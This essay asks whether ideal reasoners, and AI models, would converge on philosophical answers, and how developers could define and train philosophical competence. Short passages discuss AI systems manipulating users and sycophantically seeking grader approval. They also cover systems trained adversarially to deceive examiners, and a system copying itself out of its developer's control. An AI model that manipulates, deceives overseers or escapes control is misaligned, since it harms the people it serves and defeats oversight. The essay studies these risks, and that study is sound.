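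Reasoners of kind K would all reach the same answer to question Q if they improved their reasoning in manner M, whichever view in S they started from.

The claim is trivial if M says that people have reasoned well only if they reach the approved answer. It is almost certainly false if S contains every possible set of views, because a gambler who thinks black is due and distrusts all evidence against this will never change his mind. K might cover only human beings or every possible mind. Q might be broad, such as whether everything is physical, or so detailed that even physicalists disagree about it. If philosophy resembles Wei Dai's machine that never signals it has finished, ideal reasoners might eventually agree without ever knowing that their agreement was final.

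Agreement can also have different causes. People who multiply 17 by 17 agree on 289 because that is the answer, and a pocket calculator gives the same result. People also agree that the moon looks larger near the horizon, but only because their visual systems are alike, and a camera records no such difference. One can tell the two causes apart by varying the reasoners as much as possible. If very different minds still agree, they have probably all found a fact. If they disagree, the original agreement probably came from something the original minds had in common.

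### What philosophers believe now

In late 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the second PhilPapers Survey. They invited 7,685 philosophers from departments around the world, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. To measure change since the first survey in 2009, they separately analyzed responses from about 100 leading departments similar to those in the earlier sample. The last column below counts only people who chose a single answer, so its figures are often lower.

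| Question | Main answers in 2020, all respondents | Leading answer in comparable departments, 2009 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world we can know about? | Yes 79.5% | Yes: 81.6%, 83.2% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 51.9%, no 32.1% | Yes: 56.5%, 57.4% |
| Is there free will? | Yes, even if earlier causes determine everything 59.2%; yes, but only if they don't 18.8%; no 11.2% | The first of these: 59.1%, 62.8% |
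| Are there moral facts? | Yes 62.1%, no 26.1% | Yes: 56.4%, 59.9% |
| What is the basis of ethics? | Virtues 37.0%, duties 32.1%, consequences 30.6% | Duties: 25.9%, 22.5% |
| One box or two in Newcomb's problem? | Two 39.0%, one 31.2% | Two: 31.4%, 31.2% |

Most philosophers who took both surveys had hardly changed their views. But the profession's most popular view on a question sometimes reverses. Between the surveys, the most popular view of beauty went from objective to subjective.

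Even Gettier's result is less widely accepted than its reputation suggests. About 24% of those who answered the question about knowledge accepted or leaned toward the view that it is justified true belief, 32% preferred some other analysis, and 31% thought it has no analysis. (Some of the 24% may understand "justified" so strictly that Smith's belief in Gettier's example isn't justified.) When asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, about 70% said yes and 19% said no. If the majority is right, two reasoners could share all their evidence, make no mistakes and still never agree.

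The respondents were mostly analytic philosophers who publish in English, and eleven years is a short time in philosophy. But the survey gives little sign that philosophers are about to settle their main questions.

### Progress without agreement

Chalmers had already argued from the 2009 results that philosophers converge too little. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), he defines convergence over a period as the increase in agreement from its start to its end. One measure of agreement he suggests is

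agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Among philosophers in comparable departments who chose a side on whether the mind is physical, about 68% said in 2009 that it is. Two of them picked at random would disagree about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if they had all tossed coins. On a scale where 0 is the coin-toss level and 1 means that everyone agreed, agreement was therefore 1 − 0.44/0.50, or about 0.12. By 2020 it was about 0.14.

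Chalmers counts convergence as "large" if it matches that of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period. His argument then has two premises:

(1) There has not been large convergence on the big questions of philosophy.

(2) If there has not been large convergence on them, there has not been large convergence to the truth about them.

The second premise could be false if scientists had mostly converged on errors while philosophers slowly found truths, but few people believe that. Chalmers supports the first premise by comparing two lists of problems. David Hilbert posed 23 problems for mathematicians in 1900, and by 2014 they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* appeared in 1912, and philosophers haven't reached general agreement on any of its problems. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) still finds no convergence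 on the big questions, despite long-term growth in how much philosophers publish.

Chalmers' explanation is that a philosopher can usually reject a premise of an opponent's argument without giving up much else, whereas a mathematician who rejects an axiom, or a chemist who rejects a well-replicated measurement, has to give up much more. Philosophical arguments therefore tend to eliminate crude versions of a view but not refined ones, so people who disagreed at the start still disagree but hold more sophisticated positions.

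Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, replies that philosophers have solved many problems, and that people overlook this because a new problem on the same topic replaces each old one. His main example is Descartes' problem about mind and body, which he presents as a conflict between three claims:

- Every truth either is about extension (the property of taking up space) or depends on truths about extension.
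- Truths about consciousness are neither.
- There are truths about consciousness.

Descartes kept the second and third claims and concluded that materialism is false. But he assumed that matter is simply extension. Philosophers and scientists later came to think that matter is something that fills space, whatever its nature, so they could give up the first claim without giving up materialism. In a post on OUPblog, Stoljar adds an example from 1960, when Quine asked how words can have meaning if only behaviour can fix their meaning and behaviour fails to do so. Philosophers have since dropped the assumption that only behaviour can fix it. Stoljar argues that if today's questions are new, disagreement about them is no more alarming than disagreement about new questions in any other field.

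Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, objects that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as in the seventeenth century. Stoljar seems right that Descartes' version of the problem is no longer open, and this is real progress. But philosophers still disagree about the broad question of whether the mind is physical, which Descartes could easily have answered. 52% now say that it is and 32% say that it isn't. Chalmers' thesis is about this broad question, which has survived even though the more refined ones have changed.

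Berlin's account suggests another defence of philosophers' record, which is that the problems they solve leave the field. Williamson (2005) observes that progress in philosophy tends to create new disciplines, such as logic and formal semantics, where researchers tolerate less dissent. Chalmers accepts this but points out that the new discipline often doesn't answer the original question. Psychologists, for example, haven't settled how mind and body are related. The defence also fails to explain why the remaining questions have gone unsolved for centuries.

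### Ethics

Present disagreement doesn't show what ideal reasoners would think. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that they would agree about how to act, and that moral facts depend on this agreement. On his account, a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it in her actual circumstances. The rational self is an adviser, not a model to copy. For example, a fully rational woman could take a short cut through a casino, but she would advise her actual self, who can't resist roulette, to walk round it.

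An ideal adviser has no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that fit together. Two advisers could apparently meet these conditions and still want different things. Smith therefore added that all such advisers must end up wanting the same things, because otherwise people's reasons would depend on the desires they happened to start with, which he considered arbitrary.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, asks what the advisers would have to agree about. Smith can treat a taste as part of a person's circumstances, so that all advisers agree that someone who likes chocolate should have it, whether or not they like it themselves. But people also have ideals, which they want to live by even if their tastes change. Someone who opposes cruelty doesn't want to be cruel even if she came to enjoy it. The advisers would have to agree on which preferences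 are tastes and which are ideals, and then on the ideals themselves. These include personal ideals, such as always dressing well, that few people consider moral requirements. Agreement on all of this is much less plausible than agreement that murder is wrong.

Sobel also doubts that reasons require agreement. Liking chocolate seems to give someone a reason to choose it, even though she could have been perfectly rational without liking it. On Smith's view, by contrast, if a flawless reasoner learns that other flawless reasoners want something else, she also learns that she has no reason to pursue what she wants. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* uses Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal to challenge the demand for unanimity. If even one such person could be fully rational and remain content with his career, Smith's condition would fail for everyone.

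Smith drew on history for his optimism that ideal reasoners would agree. He wrote that moral argument "tends to elicit the agreement of our fellows", a claim that *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines. The historical record supports him only if arguments produced the agreement, but armies, laws and the wish to fit in have produced a good deal of it.

Michael Smith has since given up this route, which he calls a dead end in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). He starts instead from what it is to be an agent, which is to have the capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy one's desires in it. He now thinks moral duties follow from this. If he is right, all reasoners would share a starting point just by being reasoners, and nobody would have to predict whether they would agree. But a burglar also has both capacities, and deriving a duty not to burgle from them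 takes a substantial argument.

Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that three moral theories converge on the same principles. Kantians, in his version, hold that people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept. Parfit argued that everyone has impartial reasons to want the principles that would make things go best, that nobody's personal reasons against them are decisive, and that no rival principles have this advantage. He concluded that Kantians should accept the same principles as those who judge rules by their consequences. He added that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, so they also pass the test of a third theory, contractualism. He compared the defenders of all three to people climbing one mountain from different sides. However, the theories that converge are versions Parfit had revised, and they do not include the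 view that every single act should be judged by its consequences.

Sharon Street challenges the premise about impartial reasons with the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, imagines his victims' pain vividly, and never wavers. Street thinks that a person's reasons come from what he already values, and concludes that Caligula has reason to torture people, although everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him. Parfit would answer that Caligula is blind to a reason, as someone might be blind to a fact.

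Parfit's example of such blindness was a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's observation that, if this man begins to mind the pain at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. Requiring coherence might therefore correct him, but it wouldn't correct Caligula, whose desires don't conflict in this way.

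It seems that good reasoning alone wouldn't make every possible mind agree about ethics, unless reasoning includes a way to perceive moral facts. Convergence among humans is more plausible, since nearly all of them start with some concern for others, but that agreement might come from what human minds have in common. Even simulated agents who seek reflective equilibrium by the same rules often end up with different views. In an interview with Forethought, Dai discusses whether a good future needs philosophical convergence or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

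### Metaphysics

If people agreed about matter and consciousness only because they shared a way of thinking, their agreement would be no more informative than their shared impression that the moon is larger near the horizon. The more pressing worry in metaphysics is that people couldn't find the answers even if they reasoned as well as they can.

Peter van Inwagen thinks that a philosophical argument succeeds only if it would persuade ideal reasoners who begin undecided and hear an ideal opponent's objections. He doubts that any argument for a substantial positive thesis has met this standard. Chalmers replies that disputes between actual philosophers can't establish that none has, because humans are much too far from ideal.

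Van Inwagen also argues that people are probably not intelligent enough to answer the big questions. If answering them takes a certain level of intelligence, humans can't be far above that level, or they would have made more progress. It would be a coincidence if they were only just at it, so they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans do seem to be only just at the level required for advanced mathematics and science, where progress is slow and difficult but real. The coincidence has therefore happened at least once, and philosophy may be another case.

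Colin McGinn reached a similar conclusion by considering how human minds work. In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), he suggested that humans understand things by seeing how parts combine according to laws, as atoms make a molecule. Consciousness doesn't seem to result from neurons in this way, so it may have a natural explanation that humans can't grasp, much as a dog can't grasp algebra. If McGinn is right, even ideal human reasoners could at best agree that they don't know. A differently built mind might do better, although one that had learned to think from human texts might have the same limit.

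Chalmers is more hopeful. He argues that someone who knew all the fundamental empirical truths and reasoned ideally could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. On this view, lasting disagreement has one of four causes: the question has no true answer, the dispute is verbal, someone lacks an empirical fact, or someone is reasoning badly. He suspects that many of the hardest questions belong in the last group. Other disputes may be verbal. In the survey, 35% of respondents said that things make up a further object only under some conditions, 27% said they always do, and 8% said they never do. Those who think this dispute is verbal would expect better reasoning to end it without showing that one side was right.

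### Decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, nobody lacks a relevant fact. A very reliable predictor has prepared two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. A closed one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already made its choice. If it is right 99% of the time, then

expected payoff for one box = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

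expected payoff for both boxes = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Evidential decision theorists, who treat an act as evidence about its outcome, take one box. Causal decision theorists point out that nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box, and that whatever it contains, you will be $1,000 richer if you take both.

Both sides of the dispute over Newcomb's problem accept the story, the arithmetic and the prediction that people who take one box will usually leave richer. Causal theorists say that the predictor rewards irrational people. Since the two sides already agree on the facts, more information can't settle the dispute. Appealing to ideal reasoners is circular, because it requires first settling whether an ideal reasoner decides by evidence or by causes. In the comparable departments, support for one box fell from 21.3% to 20.1% between the surveys, and support for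 two boxes fell from 31.4% to 31.2%.

The two sides agree about more than those figures suggest. Before the predictor makes its prediction, a causal theorist would also want to become the kind of person who takes one box, since that would cause the million to be there. So they give the same answer if "What is it rational to do?" means "Which disposition should I want to acquire beforehand?" They disagree about what to do once the contents of the boxes are fixed. They also disagree about whether that is a deep question about rationality or partly a dispute over the word "rational".

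### Whether more capable models agree

Language models let us watch reasoners become more capable within a few years. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) tested them on problems like Newcomb's, using some questions whose answers all decision theorists accept and others that asked for opinions on disputed points. The models of the time differed considerably in their opinions, but those that did better on the factual questions tended to favour evidential decision theory. Human decision theorists lean the other way, and are more inclined than other philosophers to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Greater skill therefore accompanied opposite opinions in the two groups, so in at least one of them it can't have been leading toward the truth. Those models are now obsolete, and the trend may not have lasted.

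Newer evidence suggests that more capable models rate arguments more like human experts do. But they don't all agree on which questions deserve an answer. Some recent models rejected far more of the nonsensical questions in BullshitBench v2 than others did. This somewhat resembles the pattern Chalmers describes in people, who come to agree about the quality of an argument long before they agree about its conclusion. To find out whether models are converging, researchers would need to ask several generations of models from each developer the same disputed questions, and check that the answers don't just depend on how the questions are worded.

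Suppose ideal reasoners did converge. In *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, Julia Smith (2024) uses a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 to explain when agreement is evidence of truth. If the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

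Smith thinks that philosophers are independent enough, because they judge one another's arguments for themselves, but that nobody has good reason to consider them reliable enough. People tend to find evidence more convincing when it supports what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies of whether it deters murder, and each group found the study that supported its view more convincing. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect against this tendency. Smith concludes that agreement among philosophers doesn't give even a weak reason to accept what they agree on. That seems too strong for narrow questions on which few people have prior convictions, such as whether an argument is valid, but it is a reasonable warning about God and free will. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion who took a side in the 2020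 survey, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and many of these theists probably chose the subject because they already believed in God.

With language models, lack of independence is the greater problem. Developers train different models on much of the same text, by similar methods, and sometimes on other models' output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time.) Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

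A short calculation shows how much this matters. Nine judges consider a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely at the start, and each judge is right 70% of the time. If they are independent and all say yes, the odds in favour of yes are

(0.7 / 0.3)⁹ ≈ 2,050 to 1.

Now suppose that half the time all nine repeat what one common source told them, and that this source is also right 70% of the time. The rest of the time they judge independently. Each judge is exactly as accurate as before, but if all nine say yes, the odds are only

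(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁹) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁹) ≈ 2.5 to 1.

That is a probability of 71%, compared with 70% for a single judge, so the other eight add almost nothing. A vote of six to three would be better evidence, because it could happen only if the judges had decided independently. The odds that the majority was right would then be (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. With a common source half the time, the majority of even a million judges would be right only 85% of the time. Real models don't switch so neatly between copying and independence, but their unanimity has the same weakness, because they would also agree if they had all learned the same mistake.

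Agreement among the models would be stronger evidence if developers had deliberately made them different. In another interview with Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog discusses training AI systems on different epistemic constitutions and looking for convergence among them. The systems would then have different rules, but they would still learn from the same human writing. He also warns that people may select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them. If developers in a society that accepted slavery had done this, all their systems might have defended slavery, whatever their constitutions.

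## Specifying philosophical competence without an agreed theory of it

A developer who discards AI systems for defending strange moral conclusions is using answers she already accepts to choose between ways of reasoning. She could instead choose a way of reasoning first and accept whatever answers it leads to. But then she needs a reason to trust it, and the obvious one would be that it gives right answers. Philosophers call this circle the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces it to Sextus Empiricus, who presented it as an issue between the Stoics and the sceptics of Plato's Academy.

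### Sorting apples

Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, explains the circle with an image from Descartes. Someone with a pile of apples wants to throw out the bad ones before they spoil the rest. She can do this because she knows how good and bad apples look, feel and taste. Someone who wants to sort his beliefs has no such test yet. If he goes looking for one, he finds that there are good and bad tests, and now he has to sort those too. Chisholm puts the difficulty as two questions:

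A. What do we know?

B. How are we to decide, in any particular case, whether we know?

A sceptic argues that we can't tell which beliefs are good without a rule for separating good beliefs from bad ones, and can't find that rule without first knowing which beliefs are good, so we can do neither. Chisholm describes two ways to start anyway. "Methodists" begin with a rule. John Locke, for example, held that a belief is good if it comes from sense experience in the right way, and he judged particular beliefs by that rule. "Particularists" begin with particular beliefs. G. E. Moore would raise his hand, observe that he knew it was a hand, and conclude that any theory implying otherwise was wrong.

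Chisholm objects that methodists start from a sweeping rule without giving a reason to choose it over another. He also objects that Locke's rule rejects things we do know. When David Hume applied it strictly, he was left with little more than his own present sensations. Chisholm prefers to collect clear cases of knowledge and then look for rules that fit them, as Aristotle did with valid arguments. Chisholm admits that this takes for granted what the sceptic and the methodist deny. He argues that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question", and that the sceptic does this too.

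Developers of AI face the same choice. A particularist developer would collect philosophical answers that she is sure of and select systems that match them. This works for some questions. The raters who agreed on where the Aunt Dahlia argument goes wrong didn't need a theory of argument first. But Chisholm's clear cases of knowledge are about hands and buildings, and most philosophical questions concern less obvious cases. A methodist developer would write rules for good reasoning and accept what follows from them. Her rules might expose an error that everyone around her shares, or they might exclude good questions, as the verification criterion did.

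Reflective equilibrium seems to avoid the circularity because it starts with beliefs about both cases and methods and revises both. The epistemologist Earl Conee proposes starting from what *seems* true, without assuming that any of it is. A defence of his proposal, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares methods to speed limits. A driver who never goes above 50 miles an hour obeys a limit of 50 even if she has never heard of it, and a person can likewise revise her views toward equilibrium without first assuming that this is a good method. But if she ends up believing that it is, she has relied on the method to reach that belief, and philosophers disagree about whether that is harmless. Greco (2021), in *Epistemology*, adds that even a correct arrangement of sound intuitions doesn't guarantee philosophical insight.

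A language model follows habits of reasoning that nobody wrote down. If a developer asks the model whether those habits are good, it uses those same habits to answer.

### Five definitions and three awkward reasoners

Suppose the developer decides to define philosophical competence and test systems against the definition. She might call a system competent if it

1. reaches true answers;
2. matches good human philosophers;
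3. reasons in ways that people would endorse on reflection;
4. uses methods that succeed where people can check the answers; or
5. follows an explicit theory of philosophy.

Three imaginary reasoners show how these definitions differ. The sophist can make either side of any question convincing, and he argues for whichever side his audience will reward. The student, who lives at a royal court in 1650, has learned everything his teachers know and defends the divine right of kings as ably as they do. The alien is consistent and open to argument, but she started out convinced that pain matters only if somebody writes it down, so she accepts that a hospital could improve the world by not recording its patients' pain.

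A good definition should exclude the sophist. It should give the student credit for his skill, but it should count against him that he would never find his teachers' mistake. The alien is harder to place, because some philosophers would say that she reasons perfectly well from values that happen not to be ours. (Judging definitions by such cases is itself particularism, so a strict methodist needn't accept the results.)

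| Definition | Sophist | Student | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Fails, except when he happens to defend a truth | Fails on kings | Fails if there are facts about which pains matter |
| Matching good philosophers | Passes if he imitates them well | Passes in 1650 | Fails |
| Endorsement on reflection | Fails, unless he can influence the reflection | Fails if the reflection goes far enough | Fails if humans do the reflecting |
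| Success where people can check | Fails, unless he cheats only where nobody can check | Fails if he must use the same rules everywhere | Passes |
| Explicit theory | Passes if the theory has loopholes | Passes if the theory is his teachers' | Depends on the theory |

The most natural definition of philosophical competence is reaching true answers, but it is also the least usable, because anyone who could apply it would already have the answers. It rewards luck too, since a sophist whose client happens to be right scores as well as someone who worked the answer out. An oracle that printed only a correct "yes" or "no" would get a perfect score, though some philosophers would think it left out what matters in philosophy. In a discussion on Leiter Reports, Dan Kaufman rejects the idea that philosophy aims to accumulate important truths. A commenter there argues that even if it does, philosophers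 may value coming to understand something through their own work. A correct oracle would still be worth having, but nobody could tell whether it was correct.

A developer can test today whether a system matches good philosophers, once she has decided which philosophers are good. If the court had made that decision in 1650, the student would have passed. A system can also meet this definition without being any better than the philosophers it matches. In July 2026 Bentham's Bulldog judged that current models answered philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but not as well as doctoral students. He expects later models to become sharper than the best human philosophers, but he doubts that this alone would settle the hardest questions, because the best human philosophers haven't come close to agreeing on them.

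An explicit theory would be the most useful of the five if anyone had one. In AI Impacts' essay on the subject, Thane Ruthenis explains that it would give people clear guidelines for doing philosophy and for judging whether they had succeeded. But an explicit theory can be wrong. The logical positivists had one and built their philosophy around the verification criterion, and Bentham's Bulldog says philosophers now know that their view is false. A machine that faithfully followed their theory would have been in the same position as the student three centuries earlier.

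The other two definitions have had more thorough defences, from writers who know that no theory of this kind exists.

### Carlsmith's human-like philosophy

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes here only for himself, defends a version of endorsement on reflection. Carlsmith begins with one thing philosophers do, which is to work out how a concept applies to out-of-distribution cases, those unlike the cases people learned it from. For example, people learn the word "knows" from everyday examples, and then Gettier asks them whether Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Their judgments about the familiar cases are like a model's training data. Sometimes the new cases also lead people to revise their judgments about the old ones, as when someone who has always eaten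 meat concludes that eating it is wrong.

AI systems will have to do a lot of this, because they will help create unprecedented situations and will make decisions with far more information and ability than people had when they formed their concepts.

Carlsmith calls what he wants "human-like" philosophy, not "correct" philosophy, because there may be no correct way to extend some concepts. For example, people's existing moral practices may not determine whether it is permissible to use pigs in medical experiments. People can still care a lot about how an AI system answers that question, because some ways of extending their morality are *theirs*, even if they can't say what those ways are. Teaching a machine philosophy would then be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics. Carlsmith leaves open that a correct way exists, but he suspects that the point applies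 beyond ethics. When science overturns the picture of the world behind a concept, there may be no fact about whether the concept still applies, only people's tendency to keep using it or to drop it.

He then separates two things that a developer needs:

- *capability*: the system is good at the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection;
- *disposition*: the system actually does that kind of philosophy, and not some other kind.

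Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability. A superintelligent system could presumably work out how people would extend their ethics to a new case, but it might ignore the result, just as the sophist can recognize a good argument and prefer a profitable one. So Carlsmith thinks disposition is the main problem. How soon the capability arrives also matters, because people will rely on earlier and weaker systems for safety work.

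Disposition is hard to train because feedback is poor. Someone teaching a system to forecast the distant future can at least grade its forecasts for next month. Someone teaching it ethics can see which views later become popular, but popularity doesn't show that they are right.

### The case of manipulation

Carlsmith's main example is the concept of manipulation. Suppose an AI system is helping a man give up smoking. It predicts that he will stop at once if it shows him a picture of his daughter crying at a funeral, and probably in a year or two if it goes through the medical statistics with him instead. Everyone agrees that it mustn't brainwash him, but it is much less clear whether showing him the picture would be manipulation.

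People have a rough idea of what counts as manipulation, which comes from dealing with parents, teachers and advertisers. None of these can predict or control other people nearly as well as Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to. A system that was trying not to manipulate anyone would therefore meet out-of-distribution cases all the time. It couldn't always ask for guidance, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. Asking could itself be manipulative, because if the system knows that one wording of its question will get the answer "go ahead" and another will get "don't", it chooses the answer by choosing the wording.

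Carlsmith thinks that systematic manipulation of humanity by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe, one from which people could not recover, but he doesn't think most philosophical errors would be. People have presumably been wrong about many everyday ethical questions without causing such a catastrophe. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone or copy itself out of its developer's control. Being borderline often makes a case matter less. For example, someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer counts as alive.

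A system's concepts don't need to be perfect. It might have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", and still be honest in every case that comes up. This is more likely if it treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour than if it tries to be as honest as possible, since maximizing anything tends to lead to strange cases.

This suggests that developers would first build systems that don't go rogue, then use them for tasks where some alien concepts are tolerable, and then have them help with the delicate questions. Carlsmith admits that manipulation is a problem for this order, because from the first stage on, people would be talking to systems able to manipulate them.

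### Whose reflection counts

People would not all endorse the same philosophy, even after a lot of reflection. Two smokers' families would disagree about whether the funeral picture was an act of love or emotional blackmail. Carlsmith raises this difficulty and answers that "whose version of philosophy?" has the same structure as the familiar question of whom an AI system should be aligned to. Most of the technical problems are the same whoever it is, so he assumes only that it is some human or group of humans.

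This division of labour is reasonable, since engineers can work on how to steer AI systems before people agree on where to steer them. But it leaves part of the definition unspecified, and a developer has to specify that part before she can test a system. In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Wei Dai argues that nobody knows an acceptable way to do so. Philosophers disagree so much that many of their views and methods must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition on the rest of humanity without its consent, or they could have AI systems reproduce the whole range of human traditions or some compromise between them. A compromise would be fairer but not necessarily wiser, because the traditions might share a mistake, just as the court of 1650 could have consulted every other court in Europe about the rights of kings and still been wrong.

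Another commenter warned against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy, because philosophers dispute whether it is a good method. Carlsmith says only that philosophers typically work this way. A developer who included it in the definition would be making a methodist's assumption and would need to justify it to critics.

### Borrowing methods from checkable fields

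Carl Shulman's proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog reported for Forethought in July 2026, relies less on anyone's reflection, because developers would choose an epistemic constitution for philosophy by its success in fields where answers can be checked. Some constitutions might also favour intuitions about cases, and others intuitions about principles. Developers could combine the answers from several of the best constitutions, so that the quirks of any one had less influence.

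Shulman explained his reasoning in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, using a reform in science as one of his models. Perhaps half of the results published in leading journals don't hold up when other researchers repeat the studies, often because the original researchers decided how to present their data after seeing them. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are. Shulman reports that these results hold up about as well as they should. The journals could adopt this rule without knowing the right answers, and its record is a reason to trust it for studies that nobody can repeat.

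Shulman wants the set of rules to be small and simple, because a long enough rule book could contain all the answers its writers wanted. He would also train a system to deceive its examiners while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until the deception failed. This would make sophistry harder, provided that the same rules applied to every subject. Shulman expects some companies to get round this by selling systems that reason normally about whether a program will run but use contorted logic about the customer's religion or politics.

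In the most demanding check Shulman suggests, developers could give a system only what people knew in 1900 and see whether its rules lead it to anticipate quantum mechanics. But there are few such tests, and they overlap. He points out that a system that has learned the answer about quantum mechanics has also learned something about nuclear weapons.

A small number of tests is a serious limitation if developers try many constitutions. Suppose they try 1,000 that are no better than tossing a coin, and ask each of them 20 independent yes-or-no questions. The chance that a given one gets at least 15 right is

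(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.021,

so about 21 worthless constitutions would score 75% or more. With 200 independent questions, practically none would. Developers therefore need plenty of questions from fields such as short-term forecasting, where answers keep arriving, even though those fields are less like philosophy.

Shulman gives the divine right of kings as an example of a belief that better reasoning can remove. The doctrine rested partly on the factual claim that God had given monarchs a mandate, and some of the scholars who defended it lived on the monarchs' money. If the student had to judge that claim by the standards he would apply to a foreign astronomer's observations, he would soon have trouble defending it. Shulman's proposal seems well suited to correcting moral errors that rest on factual ones.

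An alien who believes that only recorded pain matters could be the best at mathematics, physics and forecasting without ever having a reason to change her view, because it doesn't predict anything. Bentham's Bulldog concedes this objection about starting intuitions and adds that careful reasoning may only make a person's errors more coherent. But he also notes that evolution produced creatures who know some philosophy without ever rewarding anyone for being right about Newcomb's problem, and training for general intelligence might do the same. He puts the chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%.

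The comparison between AI training and evolution is more convincing for logic than for ethics. People's moral intuitions presumably owe a lot to raising children and living in groups, and training that rewards only proofs and forecasts might not supply a substitute. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to learn human intuitions from their training text, and current models describe pointless agony as bad. But intuitions learned this way come from human writing rather than from success in fields where answers can be checked, so they could include errors in that writing.

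In the comments on Forethought, someone suggested adding test questions about unverifiable matters on which people are already confident. A reader replied that this avoids the question of which philosophical method should decide what counts as a "right answer". This is Chisholm's wheel again, which Nicholas Rescher had met in the 1970s when he proposed to judge a method by whether it achieves its purpose and then to show that its success is connected with truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that he could show this only by appealing to how well everything fits together, which is another criterion. Shulman's proposal is still better than choosing a method by taste, because it eliminates methods that fail where we can check them.

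### Recognizing better philosophy than one's own

Both proposals would benefit from people who can recognize better philosophy than their own. Bentham's Bulldog's plan to have each generation of AI systems grade the next relies entirely on this ability, and Carlsmith wants to use it too. For example, anyone can follow Gettier's paper in a few minutes, though Ayer and Chisholm had apparently not thought of such a case. Shulman's general explanation is that it can be easier to trace a chain of reasoning than to find it, so a weaker judge may be able to catch out a stronger arguer by cross-examination. One reader on Forethought replied that it isn't at all obvious that this holds for philosophy.

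People can probably recognize good work that they couldn't have produced themselves in some philosophical tasks but not in others. A reader can recognize a counterexample once somebody has produced it. To recognize that a definition has no counterexamples, she would have to look for ones its author missed, which is no easier for her than it would be if she had written the definition. So people should be much better at recognizing refutations they couldn't have devised than at recognizing theories they couldn't have devised. If a system wrote a brilliant defence of the divine right of kings and left out the decisive objection, the grader would have to think of that objection herself.

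Better grading also might not lead to the same philosophical views. Bentham's Bulldog allows that an ideal Kantian might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, in which case successive generations of graders could produce increasingly impressive versions of both. Still, he would be surprised if the ability to recognize better work, which people have in other fields, abruptly stopped at some level of philosophy. That ability could also fade gradually. If there is a 5% chance of an error that no later generation can detect each time one generation of systems grades the next, the chance of getting through 20 generations without one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

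Dai adds in his comment that his worry about searching for whatever an evaluator approves applies to human graders too. A superhuman system that searched for their approval would do what the sophist does, but much more effectively. Carlsmith hopes to go beyond human judgment through scalable oversight, a family of techniques in which AI systems help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. Dai considers the published results underwhelming so far and expects philosophy to be especially difficult for these techniques.

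### How much understanding is enough

Dai would prefer not to depend on graders. In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he says he would count it as a solution if people understood what they are doing when they do philosophy, or what they should be doing, at least as well as they now understand what it is to do mathematics or science. Someone had suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them once they agreed with one another and with samples of human reasoning kept out of their training. Dai replied that the models might fail on entire classes of problems that nobody had thought of and so nobody would test. The student's examiners would have been in this position, since his answers agreed perfectly with theirs. Dai thought it would be less risky to put the best philosophers and AI researchers in a safe setting without time pressure,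 and let them decide what to delegate.

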